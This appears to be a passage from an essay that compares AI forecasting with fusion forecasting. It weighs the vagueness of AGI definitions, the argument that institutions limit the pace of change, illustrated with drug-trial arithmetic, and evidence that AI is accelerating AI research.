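Malhotra and Schmidt didn't classify AI, and it fits their scheme awkwardly. A large AI model is complex by Schmidt's test, because developers who change its training data often can't predict what else will change. But they can find out within weeks or months, and then make as many identical copies as they like. The model is also highly standardized, since a school in Ohio and a bank in Milan can use the same one. Its use is much less standardized, because an organization such as a hospital has to fit AI to its own records, staff and legal duties. That is more like renovating an old building, which Malhotra gives as an example of a customized technology. If the scheme carries over to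 AI, we should expect the models to improve quickly and the organizations that use them to change slowly.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Few informed sceptics deny that AI has improved at mathematics and programming. The disagreement is about general intelligence and its effects on the economy. The milestones there are vague, which makes the comparison with fusion more useful again.

Hanna and Bender (2025) complain in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning and that its definitions mostly suit the people trying to build it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people do. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said he doesn't have a one-sentence definition. The critic Monroe (2026) reports with some contempt in *The AGI Inquisition* that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia said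 the release of GPT-6 Astra meant the age of AGI had begun.

That claim was premature by OpenAI's own definition, since even a newer version of GPT-6 Astra fell short in Epoch AI's test of real office tasks two months later. Someone with a looser definition could defend the claim. Depending on the definition, a forecast of "AGI by 2030" may already have come true, or AGI may still not have arrived in 2040.

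A missed deadline is easier to recognise for fusion than for AGI. Helion could replace its goal of net electricity with an easier one, but eventually a fusion plant either supplies the grid or it doesn't. With AGI, promoters can announce that it has arrived, and sceptics can deny that the machine is really intelligent, whatever it does. An AGI forecast is more useful if the forecaster replaces the term with something an outsider could check, such as an AI that can do the work of a company's researchers without them.

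### Will institutions set the pace?

Even a clear capability milestone wouldn't settle how soon ordinary life will change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is normal in the way electricity and the internet are, which allows for enormous effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace at which people and organizations change will limit its effects more than its capability will.

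Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and because the drug might harm people. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, 4 to find and 8 to test. If AI makes the search ten times as fast, the total falls to 8.4 years. Even an instant search would leave 8 years of testing, so the whole process can't become more than 1.5 times as fast unless the trials get shorter too.

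The arithmetic applies to a single drug, but the effect on medicine as a whole could be larger. If AI finds ten times as many good candidates and hospitals can test them at the same time, patients would eventually get many more new drugs a year, though the first would still take 8 years to arrive.

Kapoor and colleagues think the delays could be shortened. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are. They want to know whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests, and they count resistance to driverless cars and bans on legal advice from AI among the obstacles. This makes their view more reasonable but harder to test, because both slow change and fast change after a successful reform would fit it. They also recently founded a research organization to study these obstacles, so they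 have a modest stake in the obstacles being important.

The argument is strongest where a mistake can kill someone or the law requires a person to decide. It is weaker where customers can start using AI without asking permission, as programmers did. It is weakest inside AI companies, which can change how they work in a week and have good reason to.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest reply to both the fusion comparison and the institutions argument is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. An AI system can write the code for its successor, run the tests and suggest what to try next, whereas a fusion experiment helps design the next one only by producing data.

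Cotra made this case in November 2026 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra argues that the company's researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Models get better through more computing power and through better algorithms. If each contributes half of the progress and the growth in computing power doesn't change, then algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because

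0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. To go three times as fast with the same computers, researchers would have to do nine times as much work. Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when people work faster, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

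The agreement between these two figures is less impressive than it looks, because people aren't very good at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's result falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If the same calculation uses 1.4, researchers only have to get about three times as much done, which is still a lot.

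The argument from fusion also applies to Anthropic's statement, in a stock market filing for prospective investors, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company can get into legal trouble for misleading people in such a filing, but the statement also makes its shares more attractive. METR, which is independent, saw the internal evidence, but much of it was removed from the published version. Anthropic says it did this to avoid helping competitors, which is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

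Cotra also makes the more dramatic point that the speed-up could compound, because better AI would bring further improvements sooner. What Cotra calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether anything like that happens depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. A simple illustration divides future progress into ten steps, each as large as one year's progress at the old pace. The first step takes 12 months, and each later step takes a fixed multiple of the previous step's time.

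| Each step takes | Time for all ten steps |
| --- | --- |
| Half as long as the last | 2 years |
| 10% less time than the last | 6.5 years |
| The same time as the last | 10 years |
| 10% more time than the last | 16 years |

Nobody knows which row describes the current situation. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but we can't tell from a single measured speed-up whether the next one will be larger or smaller.

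Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously but see a growing gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is consistent with Cotra's view, because an AI that can't produce a good paper alone can still save researchers most of their working day. But it suggests that people are still needed to choose what to work on. If that remains true, the need for people will eventually limit the speed-up.

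Cotra could also be right about AI laboratories while Kapoor and colleagues are right about nearly everything else. Even if an AI company made ten years of progress in two and gave hospitals far better software, the hospitals would still need to run trials.

### What would favour each side?

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research tests regularly with new models. If expert reviewers begin to accept papers by AI agents in blind review, one of the main reasons to expect a limit on automated research will be gone. If they still reject these papers at the end of 2027, even though time horizons have kept growing, the gap between checkable and open-ended work will look much more serious.

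A second assessment at Anthropic, preferably with less of the evidence removed, would be even more useful. If the company's progress is four times the old pace by then, without unusual growth in computing power, that would be strong evidence that the speed-up is causing further speed-up. If the pace is still about twice the old one even though the models are much better, new ideas are probably getting harder to find about as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

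Neither result would test the claim about institutions, which concerns what happens outside the laboratory. To test it, we could track how long drugs take to get from the first human trial to approval. If the time barely changes over the next five years while AI keeps improving, Kapoor and colleagues will have been right about medicine. They will have been wrong if the time falls sharply without major reform of how regulators and hospitals work. National figures for output per hour would be a broader but slower test.

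If Lifland, Halstead and colleagues are wrong about automated researchers arriving in 2027, that one miss would mean little for the comparison with fusion. But if in 2028 they predict 2030, and in 2031 they predict 2033, they will be repeatedly postponing the date, as fusion forecasters did.

If most of the companies in the survey that Physics World reported are right that fusion will arrive in the 2030s, it will have arrived late, as electric rockets did, and people will have to stop citing it as the technology that never arrives.
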